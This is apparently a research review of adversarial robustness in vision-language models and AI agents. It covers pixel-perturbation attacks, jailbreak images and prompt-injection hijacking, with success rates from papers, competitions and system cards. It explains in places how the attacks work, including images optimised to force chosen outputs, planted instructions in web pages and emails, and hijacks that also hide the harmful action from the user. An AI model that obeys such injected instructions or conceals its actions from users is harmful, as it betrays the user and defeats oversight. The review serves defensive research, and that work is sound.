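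With a robust encoder, enough information survives for the language model to learn from. Adversarial training of the rest of the model then raised accuracy on attacked questions from 25.9% to 30.2%, as the table shows. It worked best when the encoder stayed fixed. Updating the encoder too reduced the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1, perhaps because training on the much smaller instruction dataset weakened the robustness that the encoder had learned from web data.

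Adding random noise to each image before the model processes it takes much less compute than adversarial training. In Malik and colleagues' tests, this brought an ordinary LLaVA close to the robust models, even when the attacker knew about the noise and averaged over many noisy copies. But they say the noise does not protect against an attacker who has full white-box access and adapts to the defence, and they recommend it only as a practical measure against attackers who know less.

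### The cost in compute and accuracy

Adversarial training often multiplies the compute for training CLIP by five to ten, according to Wang and colleagues. They reduced this by starting with small images and few attack steps. Of about 5.8 billion training examples, 89% were 112 × 112 pixels with two-step attacks, and two shorter stages then used higher resolutions and more steps. This adversarial training took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips, and training the rest of the model took a day and a half on 32 ordinary graphics processors. A company that trains frontier models could easily afford this, although a larger encoder or more data would cost more.

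The loss of accuracy on normal images varies much more between methods. On ImageNet, ΔCLIP classified 74.8% of normal images correctly, close to the 76.6% of an ordinary CLIP encoder, and 60.0% of images attacked at 4/255. The FARE encoder scored 70.8% and 35.4%. FARE's losses were much larger on photographs that differ from its training set. On a collection of unusually difficult photographs, FARE training lowered accuracy on normal images from about 71% to 24%. Training on a wide range of images seems to prevent most of this loss, but not all. On normal satellite images, ΔCLIP scored 37.8%, against about 62% for ordinary CLIP. Under attack it scored 5.0%, below the 10% expected from guessing among the ten classes.

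Adversarial training reduces accuracy most on questions that require reading text. In Malik and colleagues' tests on normal images, LLaVA answered 42.9% of these questions correctly with ordinary CLIP, 31.0% with FARE and only 21.0% with AdvXL-H. It answered 39.0% correctly with AdvXLCLIP-L and 42.3% with the larger AdvXLCLIP-H, nearly matching ordinary CLIP. ImageNet photographs rarely require reading, whereas web images often contain words that their captions repeat, so training on web data rewards an encoder more for preserving the shapes of letters.

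ΔLLaVA scored higher than ordinary LLaVA on the same task (42.7% against 37.0%), but its encoder also has a higher resolution. When Wang and colleagues gave ordinary LLaVA a 336-pixel encoder, it scored 46.1%, ΔLLaVA scored 45.1% and Δ²LLaVA scored 38.9%. The robust encoder therefore lowered the score by one point, and training the whole model at 8/255 lowered it by another six. An agent constantly has to read menus, buttons and small print, so a developer might accept the one-point loss but not the further six. Adversarial training also protects text only weakly. Under the stronger attack at 8/255, LLaVA with AdvXLCLIP-H answered just 17.8% of these questions correctly.

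### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Robustness and accuracy on normal images may depend on different parts of the encoder. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took an ordinary CLIP encoder and replaced its layers with those of a FARE encoder, one at a time, starting from the input. Replacing only the first layer, which turns image patches into vectors, raised robust accuracy on a set of object photographs from 0% to 55.0%. Also replacing the first attention module, which lets patches exchange information, raised it to 80.7%. Replacing the remaining layers made little further difference.

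These early parts seem to work by discarding information. The robust first layer passes on broad shapes and suppresses fine detail, where much of a perturbation lies. The attention module after it produces almost the same output whatever the image. Its outputs for a blank white image and for ordinary photographs had an average cosine similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.37 in ordinary CLIP. Changes to the deeper layers mostly reduced accuracy on normal images, and they also reduced robustness on photographs of flowers, which the training did not target. The researchers think the deeper layers overfit to ImageNet.

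They therefore left CLIP's weights unchanged, filtered fine detail out of each image, and mixed a fixed pattern into the output of the first attention module. They learned the pattern from only 2,000 images. Across 16 datasets, this encoder averaged 67.0% accuracy on normal images and 57.2% on images attacked at 4/255. FARE averaged 56.2% and 52.8%, and ordinary CLIP averaged 69.8% and 0%.

The attacked scores are probably too high. FARE lost 3.4 points under attack in this test, but 28.7 points at the same budget in Schlarmann and colleagues' test, from 61.1% to 32.4%. The two tests used different but considerably overlapping sets of images, so the newer attack was probably too weak to find many of the failures. The claim that early layers provide almost all the robustness rests on similar measurements, so it needs confirmation with a stronger attack. The finding about normal images does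 not depend on the attack and fits the results for ΔCLIP and AdvXLCLIP. Much of the apparent trade-off seems to come from retraining on too narrow a set of images. Some of it may remain even with a broader set, because an encoder that ignores fine detail will also miss details that matter.

Changing the training objective has not removed the limits of retraining on ImageNet. *AdPO* (Liu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) trained the encoder inside a small vision-language model to make the model more likely to produce its description of a normal image than its description of the attacked version. This preserved more accuracy on normal images than FARE did. But in Malik and colleagues' comparison, both encoders gave similarly limited protection against the stronger attack.

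### Budgets beyond those in training

Protection against small perturbations partly extends to larger ones. Wang and colleagues tried to make each model output six chosen sentences, using ten images per sentence. With perturbations of 4/255, the attack always succeeded against ordinary LLaVA and never against any model with a robust encoder. At 16/255, it succeeded 65% of the time against the FARE version, 55% against ΔLLaVA and 3.3% against Δ²LLaVA. Training the whole model had made little difference to captions under smaller attacks, but it greatly reduced the attack's success rate at 16/255.

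An attacker who cannot make the model output a chosen sentence could still keep it from describing the image correctly. The same attack reduced Δ²LLaVA's caption score from 107.8 at 4/255 to 37.0 at 16/255.

The low success rates also depend on the test. At 8/255, Wang and colleagues made the FARE version produce the chosen sentence in only 1.7% of attempts, using 5,000 search steps. Malik and colleagues used 10,000 steps and a higher-resolution FARE encoder, and found that most such attacks succeeded but that models with AdvXLCLIP-L still resisted. These results support the ranking of the methods more than any particular success rate.

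The results for jailbreaks were similar. Schlarmann and colleagues paired optimised images with 40 harmful requests. At a perturbation size of 16/255, LLaVA complied with 24 requests when it used ordinary CLIP and 15 when it used FARE, compared with 12 and 13 for normal images, so the robust encoder removed most of the attack's effect. At 64/255, LLaVA complied with 36 requests using CLIP and 23 using FARE. The researchers call these tests preliminary because stronger jailbreaks may exist.

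Robust encoders also resist perturbations computed on ordinary ones. At 4/255, perturbations computed on another vision-language model that used CLIP reduced ordinary LLaVA's COCO score to 25.5, but LLaVA with FARE scored 108.8. A determined attacker would switch to robust open encoders as substitutes, and adversarially trained classifiers share some weaknesses with one another. Still, robust encoders would make today's standard transfer attacks much less effective.

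### Patches and written instructions

Whether this protection covers a patch depends on how much the attacker can change each pixel inside it. A model that resists every perturbation of up to 8/255 across a whole image must also resist those confined to one corner, because the attacker has fewer pixels to change. But the pixels in a printed sticker or a web page advertisement can take any value, up to 255/255 away from the original. Training with small budgets doesn't include changes this large, so the scores above don't show whether a model would resist them.

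Readable on-screen instructions are even further from what this training covers, because a model can read the screen correctly and still obey them.

The two kinds of attack become harder to separate as models improve. When Wang and colleagues attacked Δ²LLaVA at 16/255, the perturbations began to contain visible fragments of the sentence they wanted the model to output, although they had not designed the attack to produce text. In a test by McDonald and colleagues, an attack to make Δ²LLaVA call a football a cube gave the ball a box-like shape, while a perturbation that looked like noise caused the same mistake in ordinary LLaVA. Both results fit the expectation that attacks on more robust models must change things that people can see.

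McDonald and colleagues also combined perturbations with written text by putting an insulting refusal on a photograph of baseball players and perturbing the image at 16/255 to make the model repeat it. After 300 steps, the attacker's loss, which is higher when the model is less likely to repeat the refusal, was 2.0 for LLaVA, 7.0 for the FARE version and 12.4 for Δ²LLaVA. Robust encoders therefore made it harder to strengthen the written text with a perturbation. The test did not measure whether robust encoders make a model less likely to obey clear text in an unperturbed image.

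### Do companies train this way?

It is unclear whether any leading AI company trains its released models against pixel perturbations. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes no such step in its training stages. Researchers at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab helped develop AdPO, but that work presents a research method and does not describe how Alibaba trains its products.

Attacks on commercial models suggest, though only indirectly, that the companies have made little use of adversarial training, which is affordable and reduces accuracy only slightly on most normal images, at least for models of LLaVA's size. O-Attack misled frontier models on almost half of images at 8/255. Its perturbations come from ordinary CLIP encoders, so they should have worked much less well if those models had encoders like AdvXLCLIP or ΔCLIP. The comparison is loose, because the transfer tests on FARE used a smaller perturbation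 limit and an older attack.

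## Does longer reasoning make models harder to mislead?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and users or developers can often choose how much the models write. The computation used while answering is called inference compute. Companies add reasoning because it improves answers to ordinary questions, so any robustness it brought would be a by-product of making models more capable.

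The best evidence that longer reasoning makes models harder to mislead comes from text. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI gave two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, mathematics problems that included a marked block of text, and told the models to ignore the block. An attacker wrote the block to try to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the correct answer or multiply it by 7. The researchers did not train the models against these attacks. For any fixed amount of attacker effort, the attacks' success rate tended towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. The same happened in most settings when the team planted instructions in web pages that the model read to answer factual questions.

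More reasoning did not always help. When an attacker tried to get the model to multiply its answer by 7, a little more reasoning at first made the attack more successful, probably because the model needs some computation to follow that instruction. Reasoning also did not help when the rules were vague and the attacker could reword a harmful request until answering it was arguably allowed. When 40 people tried to break o1-preview by hand, they still succeeded at the highest reasoning level, though they needed an average of 22.6 attempts per success, compared with 11.0 at the lowest. Attackers can also get a model to reason less, which worked well on o1-mini. And when a model reasoned for much longer than usual at a given setting, attacks succeeded more often, apparently because it was stuck in an unproductive loop.

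Perturbed images were much harder to defend against. The team tested a version of o1 that accepts images on Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photographs with perturbations of up to 16/255, originally made to mislead Google's Bard. More reasoning lowered the attack success rate only from 46% to 39%, according to McDonald and colleagues. Zaremba and colleagues accurately describe this as a consistent improvement. But any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker, and reasoning also improved accuracy on the unperturbed photographs, so part of the seven-point gain may reflect better general accuracy rather than resistance to the attack.

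### What reasoning can recover

Let $Y$ be what a photograph really shows, $Z$ the vectors that the encoder produces from it and $A$ the model's answer to a fixed question. If the language model receives the image only through $Z$, then

$$I(Y; A) \le I(Y; Z)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Reasoning is part of the step from $Z$ to $A$. However long it continues, it cannot add information about the photograph that the encoder has lost, though it can make better use of what is left. Some information often is left, as when Claude described three sheep in a truck with a boat on top. *PDA* (2026) describes a defence that asks a model varied questions about one image and combines the answers, and it corrected more errors of this kind than prompting the model to reason did.

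McDonald and colleagues propose a related explanation, the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis, which holds that inference compute helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. A model that has trained on perturbed images and, separately, on following instructions may be able to combine the two and follow an instruction about a perturbed image. To do this, the model must be able to read the image, so the hypothesis predicts that models with robust encoders will gain most from reasoning.

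### Adding a security instruction

The researchers tested this on three models of increasing robustness: ordinary LLaVA, the FARE version and Δ²LLaVA. They reused the photograph of baseball players with an insulting refusal written on it, but this time told each model to describe only the parts of the image that weren't text. After 300 attack steps, the instruction had raised the attacker's loss on Δ²LLaVA from 12.4 to 21.1, which makes the insult thousands of times less likely. The loss on the FARE version barely changed, from 7.0 to 7.2, and ordinary LLaVA produced the insult.

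However, the researchers had started each answer themselves with a correct description of the players, so the attacker only had to make the model add the insult. Without this opening, the instruction had little effect.

In another experiment, the researchers attacked pictures of objects to make the models misstate a shape, colour or texture. To use more inference compute, they repeated a security instruction in the prompt. The table shows the average number of attack steps before the model gave the attacker's answer, without the instruction and with five copies of it.

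| Model | Budget 16/255 | Budget 64/255 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 5.7 → 7.0 | 6.2 → 7.4 |
| LLaVA with FARE | 18.8 → 27.2 | 6.7 → 9.2 |
| Δ²LLaVA | No success in 100 steps | 25.4 → 63.2 |

The FARE version, trained at 2/255, gained little at 64/255 and more at 16/255, as the hypothesis predicts. However, the 16/255 averages have standard errors of about seven steps. The instruction in the football example stated that the ball was round and told the model to trust the text if the image disagreed. A model could therefore have resisted the attack by ignoring the picture, which makes the test weaker evidence about vision than it seems. Repeating a sentence is also a crude substitute for reasoning.

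### Reasoning about attacked photographs

McDonald and colleagues then returned to Attack-Bard and had five models choose a label for each photograph, either directly or after describing the image and reasoning about it. The last column is the normal score minus the attacked score, in percentage points.

| Model | Normal images, direct → reasoned | Attacked images, direct → reasoned | Accuracy lost to the attack |
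|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% | 31.5 → 37.5 |
| LLaVA with FARE | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% | 5.5 → 5.5 |
| Δ²LLaVA | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% | 0.0 → −0.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion | 63.5% → 68.5% | 27.0% → 27.5% | 36.5 → 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion | 57.0% → 67.5% | 13.0% → 18.0% | 44.0 → 49.5 |

The two large models chose from 1,000 labels and the others from 30, so their scores are not comparable with the rest.

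The researchers stress that only the two models with robust encoders gained significantly on attacked images. That contrast depends partly on their cutoff for significance. With reasoning, ordinary LLaVA got 13 more of the 200 attacked images right, compared with 19 and 22 more for the two with robust encoders. The last column shows a clearer difference. All three models without adversarial training lost more accuracy to the attack when they reasoned, because reasoning helped them more on normal images than on attacked ones. The attack had no effect on Δ²LLaVA even without reasoning, so reasoning added its usual gain of about ten points. The models with 90 billion and 72 billion parameters followed the same pattern as ordinary LLaVA, so size gave no protection here.

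None of these models had been trained specifically to reason at length, so the researchers also tested one that had, InternVL 3.5 with a 20-billion-parameter language model. They made a second version by briefly retraining its vision encoder with FARE to make it more robust. They forced both versions to reason for a set number of tokens (words and word fragments) before answering, and averaged the results of 30 runs. Thousands of tokens of reasoning significantly improved the accuracy of the version with the robust encoder on attacked images but did little for the original.

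One of the photographs shows a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The possible answers also included dung beetle and long-horned beetle, so the snout helps identify it. In 2,048 tokens of reasoning, the model with the robust encoder mentioned the snout 28 times. The original model mentioned it four times, concluded that the insect did not have one, and gave the wrong answer. Its reasoning addressed the right feature, and its conclusion was sensible given what it detected in the image. The count of 28 is less informative, because a model that has to fill 2,048 tokens will repeat itself.

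Models that were more robust at the start did not always gain more from reasoning. With almost no reasoning, those with encoders retrained on perturbations of up to 4/255 did better on attacked images than those with encoders retrained on larger perturbations, but they gained less from further reasoning. McDonald and colleagues suggest that the retraining had already achieved most of the possible gain. The retraining had also lowered accuracy on normal images. The hypothesis may therefore describe the step from a fragile encoder to a fairly robust one better than it describes further improvements.

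The experiment that most cleanly separated seeing from reasoning gave the two tasks to different models. The LLaVA models described each attacked photograph, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose a label from the description alone. For a photograph of an American coot, a black water bird, ordinary LLaVA described an abstract picture of a person swimming, and Claude answered "seashore" whether it reasoned a little or a lot. The FARE version described a black duck, and Claude answered "drake" both times. Δ²LLaVA described a black bird, possibly a duck, and Claude answered "redshank", a wading bird, with little reasoning and "American coot" with more. Across the whole set, extra reasoning did not raise Claude's accuracy when the descriptions came from ordinary LLaVA.

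### GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of effort

In September 2026, Nie and colleagues tested O-Attack and an older transfer attack on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort, from none to "extra high". More effort did not consistently lower the attacks' success rate against either model. O-Attack's success rate against GPT-5.5 rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% at high effort, and the average similarity between the model's description and the target picture rose from 0.60 to 0.65. In one case, GPT-5.5 resisted an image when it answered without reasoning but described the attacker's target when it reasoned at high effort.

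A rise of only six points in a sample of 100 images could easily be chance. The scoring may also contribute, since a more detailed description of a false perception scores higher. Another possible reason is that long reasoning can make vision-language models rely more on text and pay less attention to the image, according to earlier findings cited in the 2026 study *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*.

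The o1 and GPT-5.5 results come from different tasks, so they do not necessarily contradict each other. The o1 model chose from a list of labels, with a prompt that focused it on robustness, so it could rule out unlikely answers. GPT-5.5 described the picture freely, and only an answer close to the attacker's target counted as a failure. The hypothesis fits both results because it predicts that reasoning will help little when perturbations already mislead a model. This argument isn't circular, because GPT-5.5's 64% without reasoning shows that perturbations already mislead it. However, the hypothesis does not predict that reasoning will make things worse, and the simpler idea that reasoning carries forward errors in perception explains the GPT-5.5 result equally well. A sharper test would give a frontier model a robust encoder and measure the effect of reasoning again, but only the companies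 that build these models can do that.

### Errors of judgement

Obeying a prompt injection is usually an error of judgement rather than perception. The model already has the information it needs, so reasoning could correct the mistake. According to Zaremba and colleagues, this requires that the model can separate the parts of its input, that rules exist for resolving conflicts between those parts, and that the model knows the rules and can apply them to unfamiliar cases. They claim that inference compute helps only with applying the rules. They met the other requirements in their mathematics problems by marking the untrusted text and telling the model to ignore it, but a web page has no such marks.

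Without added safeguards, reasoning makes models harder to mislead in some tests and easier in others. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, tested agents on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks with planted instructions. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) reports results on the same kinds of task, and Anthropic compared its models with and without reasoning in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded without added safeguards.

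| Model and task | Source | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, all four areas | Jia and colleagues | 42% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, banking and messaging | Jia and colleagues | 62% | 80% |
| Nemotron-Nano-8B, banking | Jia and colleagues | 6% | 51% |
| Qwen-Flash, banking | *Automating Agent Hijacking* | 33% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | Anthropic | 17.4% | 7.0% |
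| Claude Opus 4.8, browsing | Anthropic | 17.8% | 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, computer use | Anthropic | 6.0% | 2.3% |

Reasoning made Claude Opus 4.8 harder to mislead in one setting and easier in another, so the effect depends on more than the model. One possible reason it can make a model easier to mislead is that a model that reasons is also better at carrying out complicated instructions, including the attacker's. In newer models the effect can be slight. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), an attacking model succeeded against GPT-5.6-Terra in 19.4% of single attempts at low reasoning effort and 17.6% at high effort.

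Jia and colleagues also measured when an agent decides to obey. They replayed a task up to the moment the agent read the planted instruction, then let it continue several times from there. If $p(s)$ is the share of continuations from situation $s$ in which the agent obeys, and $\bar{p}$ is the average over all situations, the share of the variation already settled at that moment is

$$V = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_s[\,p(s)\,]}{\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})}$$

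For Qwen3-8B, $V$ was 0.91 without reasoning and 0.62 with it, so reasoning does affect the decision. It mattered most when the planted text was written to look like a message from the user. In the banking tasks, reasoning cut the success rate of that attack from 60% to 38%, compared with 36% to 29% for explicit commands to ignore earlier instructions. The researchers suggest that the agent weighs two requests that both seem legitimate, though they have not tested this directly. The agent could settle on either request, which would explain why reasoning makes some models harder to mislead and others easier.

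Reasoning can also give the attacker a new target. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that longer reasoning makes small open models more robust, much as it did for o1, but makes them less robust when attackers can access the intermediate steps.

### Zooming in to check

An agent that can crop and enlarge part of an image gets a new set of vectors for each crop, because the crop passes through the encoder again. OpenAI's o3 popularised this way of working. Models seem to vary in whether they use the crops. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) cites findings that most of the improvement from training with such tools comes from the model itself and little from the returned images. But GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly depended on the crops in *VisualNeedle*'s (2026) test of finding small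 details. Replacing every crop with a black image cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 31.2% to 8.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 56.0% to 12.0%.

That test involved no attacks, and the evidence on attacked images is mostly individual examples. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) shows o3 responding to perturbed photographs. In one case, o3 marked the centre of the picture as uncertain and zoomed in on it, but its final answer was close to the attacker's target.

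Extra views of an image help only if they don't all mislead the model in the same way. Suppose each of five views misleads a model 30% of the time. A majority vote is wrong about 16% of the time if the errors are independent, but 30% of the time if all five views fail together. *VALD* (2026), a defence that compares a model's answers to several altered versions of an image, has this weakness. When the same mistake appears in every version, the answers agree and the comparison misses it. Attackers have good reason to cause such mistakes. O-Attack optimises its perturbations over randomly cropped and resized views to make them transfer better, and this should also help them survive zooming.

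Other ways of rechecking an input have the same problem. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) perturbs images to steer the choices of computer-use agents. Compressing the images as JPEG files limited the attack's success rate to 22.6%, but the rate rose to 41.3% when the attacker accounted for compression. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes tests of web agents in which perturbations to under 5% of a page's pixels succeeded 67% of the time. In some configurations, having the agent reflect on its actions or search through alternatives even raised the success rate, because the perturbed image could influence each extra step.

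## Does capability protect agents from hijacking?

Besides reasoning better, newer agents read screens more accurately and carry out longer tasks. Companies have also trained them to resist prompt injection and added software that looks for attacks. Any of these changes could explain why a new agent is harder to hijack than its predecessor, but only some of them come with scale.

### The steps of a hijacking

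A hijacking requires four events in order. The agent reads content that an attacker controls, treats part of it as a command and carries the command out, and nothing outside the model stops the action. The probability of a hijacking is therefore

$$P(\text{hijack}) = P(\text{read}) \times P(\text{obey}\mid\text{read}) \times P(\text{act}\mid\text{obey}) \times P(\text{not stopped}\mid\text{act})$$

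where each factor assumes that the earlier events have happened. Because the factors multiply, a defence that brings any one of them close to zero is enough.

Better perception can raise the chance that an agent reads an attacker's text, and does not lower it. An agent has to read web pages and emails to do its work, and Anthropic points out that every page, embedded document and advertisement could contain a malicious instruction. A more capable agent is also better at carrying out the attacker's instructions. An agent that often gets lost in payment forms will often fail when an attacker tells it to make a payment.

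Better judgement could stop an agent from treating an attacker's text as a command, but the model receives that text and the user's request as the same kind of input. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2025) that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions". A conventional browser displays a sentence without acting on it, but an agent has to judge from meaning and context whether the sentence is an instruction it should follow.

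OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of whether agents follow malicious instructions they come across while browsing. The agents could reach a simulated message board, where posts told them to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra both found the board in at least 97.5% of runs. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so 52% is not a typical rate. Because both models almost always found the board, they differed mainly in judgement rather than perception. Astra's better judgement may not come from general capability, because OpenAI had also trained it to recognise prompt injections.

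### Perturbed screens

A perturbation can change what the agent perceives, so that a harmful action looks like a sensible way to do the user's task. The agent then has no command to reject, however good its judgement. Both the tests on web agents and the screen patches of Aichberger and colleagues showed that perturbations can mislead agents. A larger language model does not obviously help against them.

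Written instructions are easier for attackers to prepare than image perturbations. Schaeffer and colleagues' optimised images rarely worked on models other than those they were optimised against, while a written instruction needs no access to any model's weights and often works on several models. Tests of frontier agents mostly use written instructions, placed in emails, files, or the sidebars and advertisements of pages that the agent sees as screenshots. A low attack success rate in these tests is therefore no evidence that an agent would resist perturbed images.

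Checks on the agent's actions can protect against both malicious instructions and perturbed images. For example, requiring the user to approve every payment works no matter how the attacker misled the agent. A filter that searches incoming content for suspicious instructions could miss a perturbed image that contains none.

### A competition to hijack agents

Gray Swan, a security company, compared agents from many developers in a public competition it organised with several of those developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios. The participants did not know which model they were attacking.

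In each scenario, an agent worked on an ordinary task and encountered content that the participant had written. For example, a user asked for a summary of urgent emails, and a marketing message contained instructions to mark a reminder about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and, in most scenarios, also hid this from the user in its final answer.

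Participants' attacks succeeded against every model, 8,648 times in total, or in 3.2% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Excluding four trial scenarios, at least one attack worked against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

These rates understate how often agents took the harmful action, because an attempt usually failed if the agent then told the user. Gemini took the action in about 16% of attempts and met the conditions for concealment in about half of those cases. Opus 4.5 met them in only about a quarter of the cases where it took the action, which implies that it took the action in roughly 2% of attempts.

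In other respects the rules favoured the attackers, who could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn. But successes accumulated fairly steadily throughout the competition, even against the most resistant models, so participants do not seem to have been running out of attacks.

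Agents that used tools such as email and shopping services were hijacked in 4.8% of attempts, compared with 3.1% for agents that operated a computer through screenshots and 2.5% for coding agents. However, both the most vulnerable model, Gemini, and the least vulnerable, Opus 4.5, were hijacked more often with screenshots (16.2% and 1.1%) than with tools (8.9% and 0.6%).

### Capability or training recipe?

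Dziemian and colleagues compared the success rates with the models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The correlation was −0.31, so more capable models tended to be harder to hijack, but with only 13 models the result was not significant (p = 0.3). The 95% confidence interval, about −0.74 to 0.29, is compatible with anything from strong protection to a mild harmful effect.

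The correlation would be hard to interpret even with more models, because models that differ in capability also differ in their training data and methods, including any training against attacks. Companies that can afford to build the most capable models can usually afford more defensive work too, which could make capability look protective even if only the defensive work helps. Conversely, if capability does help, a capable model from a company that neglected defensive work could hide that benefit.

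Comparing models from the same company removes part of this problem. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% on the smaller Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% on the smallest, Haiku 4.5. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was more capable than its Nova 1 Premier and harder to hijack. These comparisons suggest that capability helps when models are trained similarly, but they involve few models. Haiku also used reasoning while the other two Claude models did not, and a company may give its models different amounts of defensive training.

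Models with similar capability can differ a great deal in how often they are hijacked. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond and both ran with reasoning, but attacks succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Part of this gap comes from the screenshot scenarios, which excluded Kimi because it cannot process images. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training recipe affect its robustness more than its capability does.

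To compare the models, they also reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The attacks worked 53% of the time on the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and 2.5% of the time on Opus 4.5. None of the training steps in the Qwen team's technical report is designed to defend against attacks, so Qwen3-VL's result is the closest the competition comes to testing ordinary scaling and general training alone, and the model's size did not make it robust. The 53% is somewhat inflated, though, because the collection included attacks that participants had developed against Qwen3-VL itself. The attacks worked 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini 3 Pro had an advantage because participants had not developed any of the attacks against it.

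Attacks transferred easily from strong models to weak ones. Those that worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of those from Qwen3-VL worked on Opus 4.5. One group of attacks, which used the claim that the agent was inside a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that such attacks exploit something large models share, such as training to follow instructions. If so, some of the general training that makes a model useful also makes it easier to hijack.

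### From one generation to the next

Later evidence comes mainly from system cards, the documents in which companies report their tests of a new model. For its July 2026 card on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic ran four of its models through the same tests. The Gray Swan benchmark has 1,130 attacks from a later competition with 28 new scenarios, and its score is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. In the coding and computer-use tests, an automated attacker called Shade made 200 attempts per scenario. The browser test used attacks from professional testers, with ten attempts per scenario. All the figures below are for models with reasoning turned on and no added safeguards.

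| Model | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | Coding, per attempt | Computer use, per attempt | Browser, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.0% | 7.1% | 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.3% | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 3.7% |

Opus 5 was harder to hijack than Opus 4.8 in every test, but across all the models in the table, only the Gray Swan results roughly follow capability. Sonnet 5 was the hardest to hijack in coding and browsing, even though it is less capable than the Opus and Mythos models, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5. Browser attacks succeeded eight times as often against Mythos 5 as against Opus 5, although Mythos 5 is at least as capable overall.

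On the same benchmark, the more capable GPT-5.6 models were also harder to hijack. At least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time on Sol, the most capable of the three, 30.4% on Terra and 43.9% on Luna. All three were much easier to hijack than Sonnet 5, so which company trained a model mattered more than how capable it was within its family.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, uses a larger version of the benchmark, with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Opus 5's rate within 15 attempts was 4.8% on this version and 2.0% on the earlier one, so scores from different versions cannot be combined into a single trend. On the new version, the rate was 6.5% for Fable 5 and 1.0% for Fable 5.1. OpenAI used a nearly identical collection of 1,810 attacks and reported 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra with safeguards on, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the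 other companies' models in Anthropic's comparison had rates between 24% and 53%. Gemini 3.7 Flash, from Google's smaller and cheaper line of models, had the lowest rate among them, at 9.2%. Anthropic has since released another upgrade, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Fable 5.1 remains most vulnerable in computer use. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 4.1% of the time in computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% with other tools. One possible reason is that a tool returns its results in a labelled part of the input, while a screenshot mixes the user's windows with advertisements and other people's messages. Computer-use agents have nevertheless improved quickly. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026 a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. The September figure for Fable 5.1 in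 Shade's computer-use test was 0.07%, although the attacks may have changed between the two tests.

The September card also corrects an error in the earlier ones, in which some Claude 5 runs labelled as having no reasoning had used it. In the corrected runs, attacks on Opus 5 in computer use succeeded in 0.18% of attempts with reasoning and 3.57% without, whereas the July card had shown almost no difference. For Sonnet 5, the correction lowers the rate without reasoning from 6.0% to 4.9% and leaves the rate with reasoning at 2.3%. Reasoning therefore protects Opus 5 more than the original figures suggested and Sonnet 5 somewhat less.

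### What produced the gains

OpenAI attributes its progress to adversarial training. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacking model of the same name that OpenAI trained alongside a group of defending models. OpenAI rewarded the attacker for causing a genuine failure, such as a successful prompt injection, and the defenders for resisting and still completing their original task. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI then used the attacker's prompt injections to train GPT-5.6, and had used earlier versions of the attacker on every production model since GPT-5.3.

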